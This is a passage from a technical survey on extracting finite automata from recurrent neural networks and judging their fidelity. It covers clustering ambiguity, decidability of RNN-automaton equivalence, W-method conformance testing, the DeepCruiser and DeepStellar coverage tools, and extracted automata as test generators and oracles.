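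The results depended heavily on the clustering method and its settings. K-means with eight times as many clusters as DFA states had zero ambiguity for 58% of the networks. Its average ambiguity, weighted by cluster size, was 0.018, but the worst network reached 0.67. Mean shift, which looks for peaks in the density of the vectors, went from one of the worst methods to the best as its search radius shrank. At the smallest radius, it had zero ambiguity for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks. But it sometimes used about 1,500 clusters for 2,500 vectors, and clusters that small are almost bound to be pure.

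Muškardin and colleagues found GRUs the easiest networks to cluster, whereas Wang and colleagues had failed to extract the fifth and sixth grammars from them. The number of clusters may explain much of the difference. Muškardin and colleagues allowed up to 32 clusters for the fifth grammar because its DFA has four states, while Wang and colleagues stopped at 15. The automata that Muškardin and colleagues extracted from unambiguous clusters matched the target DFAs after minimisation.

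Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose in the three networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. A tester who suspects that a network has learned its task badly therefore has more reason to distrust the clusters. In practice, the tester cannot check them with the ambiguity score, because computing it requires the correct DFA. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications cannot rely on the clustering hypothesis alone.

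Fidelity also depends on string length. According to Muškardin and colleagues, Zeng and Smyth saw the clusters become unstable when they collected hidden vectors from longer strings. Muškardin and colleagues also report that, in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, the extracted rules classified long strings more accurately than the networks did. The automata must therefore have disagreed with the networks on some of those strings, and a fidelity score based only on short strings would not have included those disagreements.

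### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, raised the more basic doubt that the states may not be in the network at all. He described two conditions that can produce "illusory finite state descriptions". One is sensitivity to initial conditions, where tiny differences between hidden vectors grow over time. The other is discrete measurement, where an observer records only which region the vector is in. The paper criticises the early extraction work of Giles and colleagues and of Watrous and Kuhn.

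A made-up network with one hidden number and one input symbol illustrates both conditions. Each time it reads the symbol, it doubles the number and drops the part before the decimal point, so 0.8 becomes 1.6 and then 0.6. It accepts if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose two prefixes have led to the values 0.1 and 0.1001. Both get the same verdicts for the next nine symbols. After the tenth, the values are 0.4 and 0.5024, so the network rejects one and accepts the other. An observer who stopped after nine symbols would put them in the same state. Closer values take longer to get different verdicts, but every region contains pairs that eventually do. To predict the current verdict and the next nine for every possible value, an automaton needs 1,024 states, and each further symbol doubles that number.

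The starting value can even determine whether any finite automaton can describe the network. The network goes from exactly 0.1 through 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 and then back to 0.2, so a five-state DFA describes it perfectly. If it starts from an irrational number instead, its verdicts never settle into a repeating pattern, and no DFA can describe them.

If an observer divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, either half can follow either half, which gives two states and four transitions. If the observer divides it into three equal parts, the lowest can lead only to itself or the middle, the middle only to the lowest or the highest, and the highest only to itself or the middle. This gives three states and a rule that the middle part never follows itself. Both descriptions are accurate, but the number of states and the rule come from the measurement, specifically from where the observer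 divided the range.

Query methods overcome the part of the objection about measurement. L* separates states only where the network's classifications differ, and an observer can't choose those classifications, as they can the regions. Weiss and colleagues' guided search uses regions but does not fix them in advance.

Extraction is still limited by how long the network is observed. If the made-up network starts from an irrational number, L* can keep finding longer counterexamples forever, much as deeper nesting kept producing new ones for balanced parentheses. CrySSMEx, which Jacobsson and colleagues designed to work without information about a network's topology or weights, is also limited by the length of its record.

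Another reply is that many trained networks do not behave like the made-up one. If a network has stable states, small differences between vectors in the same state shrink or at least stay small. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli trained networks only on short strings and observed that the networks emulated finite automata. These networks often classified all the test strings correctly, including strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The parity network of van Rossem and Saxe and the near-saturated networks of Merrill and Tsilivis are further examples. Muškardin and colleagues found that the clusters did not become more ambiguous on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, as long as the network stayed accurate.

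These results show that Kolen's illusion is not inevitable. But they come from networks that had learned a regular language well, and a tester cannot assume that the network under test has done so.

Das and Mozer accepted that a network's continuous dynamics are a poor match for the discrete behaviour of a finite automaton. They addressed this mismatch during training, using a clustering step that treats the hidden vector as a noisy version of one of a finite set of states. Like the training changes of Zeng and colleagues, this does not help with a network that is already trained.

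Sometimes no finite automaton matches what a network has learned. Wiles, Blair and Bodén agree in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can reliably represent a DFA's states as regions, but show that networks can also learn context-free languages and generalise in ways that no DFA can.

The stability test that Omlin, Giles and Miller used with the grid method partly checks whether an extracted DFA is faithful, especially if the tester also tries longer strings. If the DFA stays the same, that is good evidence that its states are right but not proof, since a string longer than any tested may still reveal a difference.

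### Computing the distance exactly

A program can decide whether two DFAs agree on every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked whether something similar is possible when one of the two is an RNN language model. Their results depend on the type of network and on how closeness is defined. The first four results in the table are for networks that have a single hidden layer, use the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and calculate with unlimited precision.

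| Question about a network R and an automaton A | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do R and A give every string the same probability? | ReLU, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| How far apart are R and A, by any distance measure? | ReLU, unlimited precision | not computable |
| Does R give any string that a DFA accepts a weight of at least c? | ReLU, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| Do R and A agree on all strings up to length m? | ReLU, unlimited precision | EXP-hard |
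| Do R and A differ by more than c on any string? | R's probabilities add up to 1 | decidable |
| Do R and A differ by more than c on any string up to length N? | R's probabilities add up to 1 | NP-hard |

Undecidable means that no program can answer the question correctly for every network. The proof uses a ReLU network's ability to simulate any computer program. The network can store a stack of binary digits as a fraction in one hidden unit, and two such stacks are enough for a general-purpose computer. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network with a single-symbol input alphabet that simulates a given program and has one unit that stays at 0 until the program halts.

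As long as that unit is 0, the network gives the symbol and the end of the string a probability of 1/2 each, which a one-state automaton can also do. If the simulated program ever halts, the unit switches to 1 and the probabilities change. The network and the automaton are equivalent exactly when the program runs forever, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in general. The result for distances follows because any distance is zero only if the two are equivalent.

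A tester might use a DFA to describe forbidden outputs and ask whether the network ever gives any of them a weight of c or more. No general procedure can establish that it never does.

EXP-hard means the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description. The proof uses an alphabet with only one symbol, so there are m + 1 strings up to length m. The problem is hard because m is written in binary, where 31 digits are enough for a limit of more than a billion. The result does not rule out checking all strings of up to 20 symbols.

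The last two questions concern the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that R and A give to any one string. If each model's probabilities add up to 1, a program can list strings and add up their probabilities until both totals reach at least 1 − c. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c in both models, so its two probabilities differ by at most c. This works with any computable activation function, but it requires knowing that the network's probabilities add up to 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof that this is undecidable for ReLU networks.

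This distance is also a weak measure of fidelity. Suppose one model gives equal probability to all binary strings of 20 symbols that start with 0, and another does the same for those that start with 1. The two models never generate the same string, yet the Chebyshev distance between them is only about 0.000002, because neither model gives any string a higher probability than that.

The NP-hardness result means that no known algorithm solves the problem quickly in every case. It applies more widely, including to LSTMs, GRUs and networks that store each number in two bits. But the network in the proof is trivial because it ignores its hidden state. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which is nondeterministic and probabilistic, with probabilities that depend on how many clauses of a logical formula a string satisfies. The proof also relies on a threshold c that shrinks exponentially with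 string length. It therefore does not show that the problem is hard for deterministic automata or for a fixed threshold such as 0.01.

Networks on real computers have finite precision, so the undecidability proof does not directly apply to them, but they still have far too many states to check one by one. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether equivalence is also undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. These results all concern the worst case, so exact comparison may be feasible for particular networks.

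### Reporting fidelity

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* points out that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate extraction. The thesis gives two reasons. Researchers extract automata for different purposes, and the results also depend on how they trained the networks, including how they generated the training strings. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the following information:

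- **The distribution.** The report should describe how the strings were generated, how long they are compared with the training strings, and what share of them the network accepts.
- **Agreement by verdict.** Separate figures for the strings that the network accepts and those that it rejects prevent the larger group from hiding failures in the smaller one. An automaton that always gives the more common verdict is a useful baseline.
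- **The sample size.** Even if 1,000 independent strings reveal no disagreement, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. The sample should not include strings that helped to build the automaton.
- **The comparison with the target.** If the target language is known, the accuracy of the network and that of the automaton belong next to the fidelity score.
- **The extraction settings.** These include the number of clusters or the tolerance, any time limit that stopped the process, and how much the automaton varied between runs.
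- **Examples of disagreement.** A few short strings can show a pattern that a percentage cannot.

The three-level automaton agrees with the network on all unbalanced strings of 20 parentheses but only 24.9% of the balanced ones. The network accepts all 12,615 strings on which they disagree, and each of these is nested at least four levels deep.

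## The extracted model as the thing to be covered

When a tester uses an extracted automaton as the coverage universe, any mismatch between the automaton and the network also distorts the coverage score.

### Coverage of the running example

Suppose an extraction method returns the correct four-state DFA for binary strings without 000, and the tester starts with the strings 1, 00 and 0101. These visit three of the four states and use four of the eight transitions. No test contains 000 or 001, so the fourth state and the other four transitions remain uncovered. Adding 0001, 001 and 0000 covers them.

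| Test | Path | States covered so far | Transitions covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q0, q0 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| 00 | q0, q1, q2 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| 0101 | q0, q1, q0, q1, q0 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| 0001 | q0, q1, q2, q3, q3 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| 001 | q0, q1, q2, q0 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| 0000 | q0, q1, q2, q3, q3 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |

A network that has learned the language passes all six tests, and so does a faulty network that accepts every string longer than 12 symbols, including those with 000. The faulty network misclassifies 5,056 of the 8,192 strings of 13 symbols, but the tests don't detect this because the longest has only four symbols.

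Extraction could easily return the four-state DFA for the faulty network too, for example if L* looks for counterexamples only among strings of up to 12 symbols. The minimal DFA that matches this network's behavior has 41 states, because it has to track the length as well as the zeros. The six tests cover every state and transition of the four-state DFA, but only 10 of the 41 states (24%) and 10 of the 82 transitions (12%) of the faithful one.

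Full coverage can also miss a fault in a network with only four states. Suppose a network goes from q2 to q1 instead of q0 when it reads a 1. The test 001 uses this faulty transition, but q0 and q1 both accept, so the test passes. Revealing the error takes a longer string such as 00100, which the network rejects even though the string doesn't contain three zeros in a row.

### The W-method

The W-method of Vasilevskii and Chow adds such longer strings systematically. It is a form of conformance testing, which compares a black-box implementation with a known automaton, the specification. As Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it, the method needs two sets of strings:

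- The state cover C contains the empty string and, for every state, a string that leads to it. In the running example, C consists of the empty string, 0, 00 and 000.
- The characterisation set W contains the empty string and, for every two states, a suffix that the automaton accepts from one and rejects from the other. In the running example, W consists of the empty string, 0 and 00.

The test suite is

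T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W

where Σ^(≤k+1) stands for all strings of up to k + 1 symbols. Each test is a string from C, followed by up to k + 1 arbitrary symbols and a suffix from W. The tester chooses k, the number of extra states that the implementation may have beyond those of the specification. If this limit is right and the implementation passes every test, it agrees with the specification on all strings, however long.

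With k = 0, the suite for the running example has 19 different strings, including 00100. These are exactly the strings that L* queried when it learned this automaton, so running them on the network again would reveal nothing new. The tester therefore needs k to be at least 1.

Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, prove the guarantee in two steps, which are easy to follow on the example:

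1. If the network passes the tests, the four strings in C lead to four states that behave differently. At most k other states remain. As long as the tests have not reached all of them, one more symbol must lead to a new one from some state already reached. Every state is therefore at most k symbols away from one of the first four.
2. One further symbol tries every transition from every state, and the suffixes in W check that each transition leads to the right state.

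The cost grows quickly with k:

| Extra states allowed (k) | Different test strings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 1 | 39 |
| 2 | 79 |
| 7 | 2,559 |
| 20 | about 21 million |
| 37 | about 2.7 trillion |

Each extra state roughly doubles the suite because the alphabet has two symbols. For the email network, which has 38 symbols, each extra state would multiply the suite by about 38. With three extra states, there would already be more than two million ways to choose the four arbitrary symbols between the other two parts. For a specification with n states and k extra states, *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives a worst-case suite length on the order of |Σ|^(k+1) · n³. The number of states in the specification therefore matters much less than the number of extra states.

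Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by allowing fewer symbols in the middle part. In a small model of a coffee machine with k = 2, leaving out two of the four inputs reduced the suite from 112 tests to 12. The smaller suite keeps the guarantee only if those inputs are not needed to reach new states, which nobody can check in a black box.

### Why a recurrent network gives no bound

To use the guarantee, the tester must know an upper limit on the number of states. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, applied the method only to control structures that a finite-state machine can model. The designer of such a structure may well know roughly how many states an implementation could have. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of uncertainty about the black box.

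For an RNN, this uncertainty has no useful limit. If the network has learned something like balanced parentheses to unlimited depth, no finite number of states is enough. Computer hardware does set a limit, but it is far too large for any practical equivalence test (Peleska, 2008). According to *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024), each Boolean variable added to an implementation can double the number of extra states. A hidden state of 100 32-bit numbers is equivalent to 3,200 such variables.

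The W-method requires an upper bound on the number of states needed to describe the network, but the size of an automaton from L* is only a lower bound. Choosing better tests cannot solve this problem because, as Kruger and colleagues note, no finite suite is complete for all possible machines. For any finite suite, a network can be right on every test and wrong on some longer string.

If the network passes the suite, either the automaton matches it exactly or the network needs more than k extra states. With k = 6, the suite for the running example has 1,279 strings, and the network that accepts everything longer than 12 symbols passes them all. The tester can correctly conclude that this network either matches the four-state DFA or needs at least 11 states. With k = 7, the suite includes strings of 13 symbols and finds the fault, but the tester would have had no reason to choose 7 rather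 than 6. To guarantee in advance that the suite covers this network, the tester would need k = 37 and 2.7 trillion tests.

If the specification itself came from the network, passing even a complete suite shows only that the extraction was faithful.

### DeepCruiser and its grid

DeepCruiser, the coverage tool that Du and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes no attempt at such a guarantee. It builds a model of the hidden states that occur on the training data and measures how many of them the tests reach. Du and colleagues designed it for speech recognition, where the inputs are long recordings and the hidden vectors have thousands of numbers. The program builds the model as follows:

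1. Run the trained network on its training data and record the hidden vector after every step.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the recorded vectors vary most. Keep the first k directions and describe each vector by its position along them.
3. Cut the range of positions in each direction into m equal intervals, which gives m^k cells. Every cell that contains a recorded vector becomes a state.
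4. Add a transition from one state to another if the network made such a step on the training data, and count how often it did.

The counts turn the model into a Markov model, in which each transition has a probability. In DeepCruiser, the probability also depends on which region of the input space the current input falls in. The successor, DeepStellar, leaves out the input and uses a simpler formula:

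Pr(s, s′) = recorded steps from s to s′ / all recorded steps from s

Let S_M be the set of states that the training data visited and S_T the set that the test suite T visits. Let δ_M and δ_T be the corresponding sets of transitions. Basic state coverage and basic transition coverage are

BSCov(T, M) = |S_T ∩ S_M| / |S_M|

BTCov(T, M) = |δ_T ∩ δ_M| / |δ_M|

By these definitions, the recordings used to build the model always score 100% on both measures, although the network has already learned from them. Reaching cells that the training data never visited does not raise a new test's score.

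Boundary coverage is a separate measure, defined as the share of cells in the n-step boundary that the tests reach. This boundary consists of all unvisited cells whose nearest visited cell is at most n steps away. The distance between two cells is the sum of the differences between their interval numbers, so the cell (5, 7, 4) is three steps from the cell (4, 7, 2). Du and colleagues expect defects in the boundary because the network was never trained on such states.

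However, nobody knows how many boundary cells real inputs can reach. In a later experiment with a network that classifies handwritten digits, a set of 10,000 images designed to fool it reached only 1.5% of the three-step boundary. Full boundary coverage may be impossible, so it is not a useful target.

The grid comes from the extraction methods of the 1990s, and Du and colleagues cite Omlin and Giles for it. They chose it because clustering and SVMs would take too much computation for large networks. DeepCruiser leaves out the original method's accept/reject labels, minimisation and check against the training strings. Unlike L*, it also never checks whether two states lead to different verdicts.

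The states in DeepCruiser's model therefore need not differ in behaviour. In the made-up network with hidden values 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, suppose the value after a 1 can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.05 without affecting any verdict. With m = 4, all these values share one cell. With m = 100, each interval is only 0.009 wide, so they fall into six cells that all represent q0. After reaching one of these cells, a tester can raise state coverage by reaching the other five without testing any new behaviour.

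The opposite error can also occur. With m = 2, the values 0 and 0.3 share a cell, so a test that visits only one of q0 and q1 counts as covering both. Principal component analysis adds to this risk because it keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, which may not be the ones that determine the output. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) argues that the fixed grid and the reduced dimensions can lose patterns in the data, and uses k-means clusters instead.

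### The speech-recognition experiment

Du and colleagues tested DeepCruiser on version 0.3.0 of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, whose LSTM has a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers. They ran the network on a random 20% of the training data, which produced about 90 billion numbers. They then reduced each hidden vector to three dimensions and tried four values of m.

They then ran DeepCruiser for 12 hours on each grid, starting with 100 recordings. The program repeatedly picks a recording and alters it slightly, for example by adding noise or changing the speed or volume, which should not change the transcript. If too many words or letters in the transcript are wrong, the program saves the altered recording as a failure. Otherwise, it keeps the recording for further changes if it covers new states.

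| m | States in the model | Coverage at the start | Coverage after 12 hours | States covered at the start | States covered after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% | about 144 | about 239 |
| 20 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% | about 661 | about 1,330 |
| 50 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% | about 5,000 | about 14,700 |
| 100 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% | about 14,500 | about 74,700 |

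The same 100 recordings cover 26.1% of the states on the coarsest grid and 5.5% on the finest, even though they cover about 100 times as many states on the finest grid. The percentage falls because the total number of states grows faster than the number of covered states as the grid becomes finer.

Du and colleagues conclude that DeepCruiser is more effective on finer grids because coverage rose by 416% with m = 100 and only 66% with m = 10. These increases are relative to the starting coverage, which is much lower on the fine grid. In percentage points, the gains are much closer, at 22.9 and 17.1, and the largest, 23.9 points, came with m = 50. Comparing grids also provides little evidence about whether coverage guidance is useful, because testing that would require an unguided run of the same length.

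### Coverage and errors

A coverage score is useful for finding faults only if suites with higher scores tend to find more of them. To look for a link, Du and colleagues took 100 recordings that the network had transcribed perfectly and generated 10,000 altered versions. They compared the states visited by each altered recording with those visited by its original, using the Jaccard index:

J(x, y) = |S_x ∩ S_y| / |S_x ∪ S_y|

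If the original visits states A, B and C and the altered version visits B, C and D, they share two of the four states visited, so the index is 2/4 = 0.5. Altered recordings with more transcription errors tended to have a lower index. Du and colleagues took this as evidence that raising state coverage would expose more errors.

This conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which compared pairs of recordings rather than test suites. An altered recording can visit very different states from its original and still add no coverage if other tests in the suite have already visited those states. To test the claim, someone would have to compare suites of the same size but different coverage and count the faults each one finds.

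There would probably be some link between the states and the errors even if the states on the grid meant nothing. The network computes its transcript from the hidden vectors, so the transcript can't change unless the vectors do. Heavier distortion probably also moves the vectors further and makes the words harder to recognise.

The index also depends on the grid. In a related test with 10,000 slightly altered recordings, more than 90% had an index of at least 0.3 when m was 10. With m = 100, the finest grid, more than 85% had an index of 0.1 or less, so almost every small change to a recording looks like new behaviour.

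*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis on two versions of DeepSpeech with 13 grids and calculated rank correlations. For version 0.1.1, the correlation between state similarity and transcript difference was strongest, at −0.54, with six dimensions and ten intervals, which gave 65,550 states. With 40 intervals, the model had 15.8 million states and the correlation was only −0.06. A finer grid thus strengthens the correlation only up to a point, after which even recordings with the same transcript share hardly any states.

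A very fine grid can also produce a model that is close to a list of the paths the training images took, so covering it means little more than repeating those paths. On the finest grid for the digit networks, the model of the LSTM had 194,765 states but only 213,978 transitions, or about 1.1 per state, so most states must have had a single successor.

### Generating tests with DeepStellar

The strongest evidence that coverage guidance helps comes from an experiment in DeepStellar. Du and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU to classify handwritten digits, both with about 98.6% test accuracy. Their test-generation program took 100 correctly classified images and spent six hours altering them, for example by rotating them or changing the contrast. It counted the altered images that the network misclassified.

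They compared four strategies. Two used the model, with three dimensions and ten intervals, to keep images that covered new states or new transitions. One made random changes without guidance. The last was DeepTest, an earlier tool that treats the unrolled RNN as an ordinary network and measures neuron coverage. The results are averages over five runs.

| Network | Strategy | State coverage | Transition coverage | Misclassified images found |
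|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | guided by states | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| LSTM | guided by transitions | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| LSTM | random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| LSTM | DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |
| GRU | guided by states | 95.9% | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| GRU | guided by transitions | 96.0% | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| GRU | random | 88.8% | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| GRU | DeepTest | 69.0% | 21.3% | 244 |

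Testing guided by states found 39 times as many misclassified images as random testing on the LSTM and 3.5 times as many on the GRU. The grid evidently contains some useful information about where to search, even though its states need not correspond to distinct behaviours.

But suites with higher coverage did not always find more failures. Transition-guided testing covered at least as much as state-guided testing on every measure, yet it found only about half as many misclassified images. Random testing also had higher transition coverage than state-guided testing and found far fewer misclassified images. State coverage is a better predictor, since both guided strategies had higher state coverage than random testing and DeepTest, but it can't explain the twofold difference between the two guided strategies.

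The number of misclassified images also doesn't measure the number of faults, because all 87,596 come from 100 originals, about 876 per original, and many could result from the same weakness in the network. Counting each one as an error assumes that the altered image still shows the same digit. The experiment doesn't show whether the strategy that produces the most misclassified images also finds the largest number of distinct weaknesses.

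Du and colleagues ran the tests for six hours because coverage tended to level off by then. By that point, the tests had visited nearly every state, but the networks still misclassified tens of thousands of altered images. Even 98% state coverage therefore did not show that a network was safe to use.

### Detecting adversarial examples

DeepStellar also uses the grid to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. It compares the states an input visits with those visited by reference inputs for which the network gives the same answer. This comparison does not require a coverage score.

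For a recording, the program converts the network's transcript to speech. The original and synthesized recordings should visit similar states if the transcript is correct, and fewer of the same states if an attack has changed it. For digits, the program compares the image with training images of the digit the network predicted. A simple classifier then uses the average similarity to detect adversarial inputs.

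Du and colleagues created 1,100 adversarial recordings from 100 originals and 11 target commands, which took about 12 days on four graphics processors. They trained the classifier on eight of the commands and tested it on the other three. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one, which is 50% for guessing.

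The best result for speech was 89.3%, with three dimensions and ten intervals. For the digit LSTM, the best results for the three attacks were between 93% and 97%, mostly on a grid with three dimensions and 80 intervals. On that grid, the speech detector scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing. The paper calls the best figures detection accuracy, but they are AUROC values, which do not measure the share of inputs classified correctly.

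Each of these best results was also the highest score among 26 combinations of grid and similarity measure, so a user who has to choose the grid before seeing any attacks should expect a lower score. The experiment does show that the hidden states contain information about whether an input is adversarial, but only a suitable grid preserves it.

### Choosing the denominator

The minimal DFA for a network's language is unique, so a tester who uses it has no choice of denominator for the coverage score. In DeepCruiser and DeepStellar, the denominator depends on which training data the analyst records and how many dimensions and intervals the analyst chooses. The score measures how much of the region visited by the recorded data is also visited by the tests, at the chosen resolution.

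The analyst can also change the score without changing the grid, by weighting states differently. DeepStellar includes two weighted versions of state coverage, one favoring states the training data visited often and the other favoring rare ones. With three dimensions and ten intervals, the same 100 recordings scored 67.9% unweighted, 99.7% when common states counted more, and 3.0% when rare states counted more.

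A percentage such as 80% therefore has no fixed meaning and can't serve as a general threshold for when to stop testing. Comparing two suites on one grid avoids different denominators, but which suite ranks higher can still depend on the grid. Du and colleagues measured the state coverage of the 100 original recordings for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, then added either 1,100 ordinary altered recordings or the 1,100 adversarial ones.

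| Dimensions | Intervals | States | Originals only | With altered recordings | With adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 595 | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 6 | 10 | 65,550 | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6 | 20 | 1,373,236 | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |

The suite with ordinary alterations scores slightly higher on the coarsest of the three grids, but the suite with adversarial recordings scores clearly higher on the other two. The adversarial suite has higher transition coverage even on the coarsest grid, at 44.0% against 37.9%. Which suite a tester chooses can therefore depend on the grid and the coverage measure, even when the tests stay the same.

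## The extracted automaton as test generator and oracle

An extracted automaton's verdicts come from the network under test. This is a problem if a tester wants to use the automaton as a test oracle as well as a coverage universe, even though it gives a verdict on every string.

The network that starts accepting again when a 1 follows 000 wrongly accepts 392 of the 1,024 ten-symbol binary strings. A perfectly faithful automaton makes the same 392 mistakes, so all 1,024 strings pass when a tester uses it as the oracle. Agreement between the network and the automaton measures how faithful the extraction is, but it is no evidence that the network is correct.

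A less faithful automaton disagrees with the network on some strings. On each of these, exactly one of the two is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which, so someone still has to supply the right answer.

### Where the right answer comes from

An extracted automaton can help to judge the network if the tester compares it with something else:

| Compared with | Who supplies the correct answer |
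|---|---|
| An automaton for the target language | Whoever wrote the specification |
| A stated property | Whoever stated it, and only for the strings it rules on |
| A person's understanding of the task | The person who reads the automaton |
| The automaton of an earlier version | Whoever approved that version |

If there is a target automaton, a program can find the shortest string on which it differs from the extracted one. It runs both automata in parallel, breadth-first, until it reaches a pair of states with different verdicts. For the faulty network, with p0 to p3 as the states of the extracted automaton, the search finds these pairs:

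| String | Target state | Extracted state | Target verdict | Extracted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | q0 | p0 | accept | accept |
| 0 | q1 | p1 | accept | accept |
| 00 | q2 | p2 | accept | accept |
| 000 | q3 | p3 | reject | reject |
| 0001 | q3 | p0 | reject | accept |

All other strings tried so far lead to pairs already in the table. Breadth-first search tries short strings first, so no string of fewer than four symbols separates the two automata. The tester then runs the network on 0001. If the network accepts it, the fault is real, however accurate the extraction was. If the network rejects it, the extracted automaton is wrong, and L* can use 0001 as a counterexample.

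The same search can compare two versions of a network. Suppose the old version was correct, but in the retrained version a 1 after two zeros leads to q1 instead of q0. The search returns 00100, which the old version accepts and the new one rejects. This comparison needs no target automaton, but it only detects a change. If the old version had the fault after 000 and retraining repaired it, the search would return 0001, and a tester who trusted the old automaton would report the repair as a failure.

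Comparing automata from two independently trained networks has the same limitation, because it reveals where the networks disagree but not which one is correct. In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) shows how learned models can support this kind of differential testing for reinforcement learning agents.

### Tests derived from the hypothesis

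An automaton can be wrong and still be useful for generating tests, because the network's own output shows whether a test has found a disagreement. In 2022, Muškardin, Aichernig, Pill and Tappler used this to improve the equivalence query of L*. Their program derives tests from each hypothesis and runs them on the network.

Their main method, random-W, builds its tests like the W-method but puts random symbols in the middle instead of trying every combination. It loses the W-method's guarantee, but its tests can go much deeper. In balanced parentheses, for example, a test can start inside two open brackets, a state that a random string over 28 symbols rarely reaches.

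Muškardin compared this with the guided search of Weiss and colleagues and with random sampling. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units and classified all their training and validation strings correctly. Each extraction could run for up to 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton, and none of the seven grammars needs more than five states.

| Tomita grammar | Guided search | Random strings | Tests from the hypothesis |
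|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 (the running example) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

All three methods stopped at four states on the running example, but on every other grammar the tests from the hypothesis led to the largest automaton. L* creates a new state only when the network's answers require one, so the smaller automata must be wrong on some strings. Muškardin therefore uses size as a measure of accuracy.

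An automaton's size does not show how often it is wrong, though. Since rare errors can add many states, the five-state automaton for the third grammar may agree with the network on almost as many random strings as the one with 3,945 states. Muškardin reports one representative run per experiment, not an average.

Another experiment on the third grammar shows that the advantage comes from finding the network's errors. In this grammar, an even number of zeros must follow every odd run of ones. Both random sampling and the tests from the hypothesis soon led to the correct five-state DFA. Random sampling then needed 33,929 tests to find a string on which the network deviated from this DFA, while testing from the hypothesis needed 1,428.

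The gap then widened, as random sampling needed another 20,143 and 30,111 tests for its next two counterexamples and stopped with a 46-state hypothesis. The other method needed between 4 and 124 tests for each of its next six. Each network error adds states to the hypothesis, and later tests can start from these states, where further errors are apparently common.

The meaning of a counterexample also changes at the five-state DFA. Earlier counterexamples are strings that the network classifies correctly and the hypothesis does not. Once the hypothesis equals the target, every counterexample is an error by the network. Muškardin could tell the two kinds apart because the target was known. Without a known target, a tester has to judge the strings one by one. A sudden rise in the number of tests needed, such as the jump to 1,428, may suggest that the hypothesis has reached the intended rule,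 but rare behaviour that the developers intended could cause the same jump.

These results also show that a person can learn only so much by reading an automaton. In a four-state diagram, a reader who knows the rule about zeros would quickly notice an arrow from q3 back to q0. But after Muškardin's tests found the first error in a network trained on the third grammar, the next two hypotheses had 60 and 350 states. An automaton small enough to read may be small because the extraction missed the faults. The counterexamples are often easier to read than the automaton.

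Muškardin also tested automata that the other methods had already accepted. For a network trained on balanced parentheses, random sampling accepted an automaton after finding two counterexamples. Random-W then found six more, each after 15 to 354 tests, with an average of 166. The sampling allowed an error rate of at most 0.1%, but that limit applies to the distribution it sampled from, and random-W draws its strings from a different one. Random-W also found new counterexamples to the automaton from the guided search, each in less than five seconds.

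A second method, the transition-focus test, was faster still. It chooses most symbols to make the hypothesis change state. In balanced parentheses, only the brackets change the state, so most symbols in a random test are letters that have no effect on it. The transition-focus method took 1 to 14 tests to find each counterexample to the automaton obtained from random sampling.

Muškardin describes many of the counterexamples from the parentheses experiments as errors by the network, but the published lists don't show whether the network accepted each string. Some of the strings, such as `((()p))`, are balanced. If the network accepted that string, the automaton was wrong to reject it.

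An extracted automaton can have a very high fidelity score and still disagree with the network on many inputs. In the 2023 TAYSIR competition, teams extracted simple models from trained networks, and Muškardin's team won with this method. For one network, an 18-state automaton had an error rate of 0.0002% on the organisers' hidden data, yet stronger tests found many counterexamples. For another, an eight-state automaton scored 100%, but stronger tests led to a ten-state automaton.

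For the competition's networks that did not behave like any finite automaton, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) used KV, another query-based learning algorithm. KV needs n rounds to build an automaton with n states, so it is easy to stop at a chosen size.

### Checking a property

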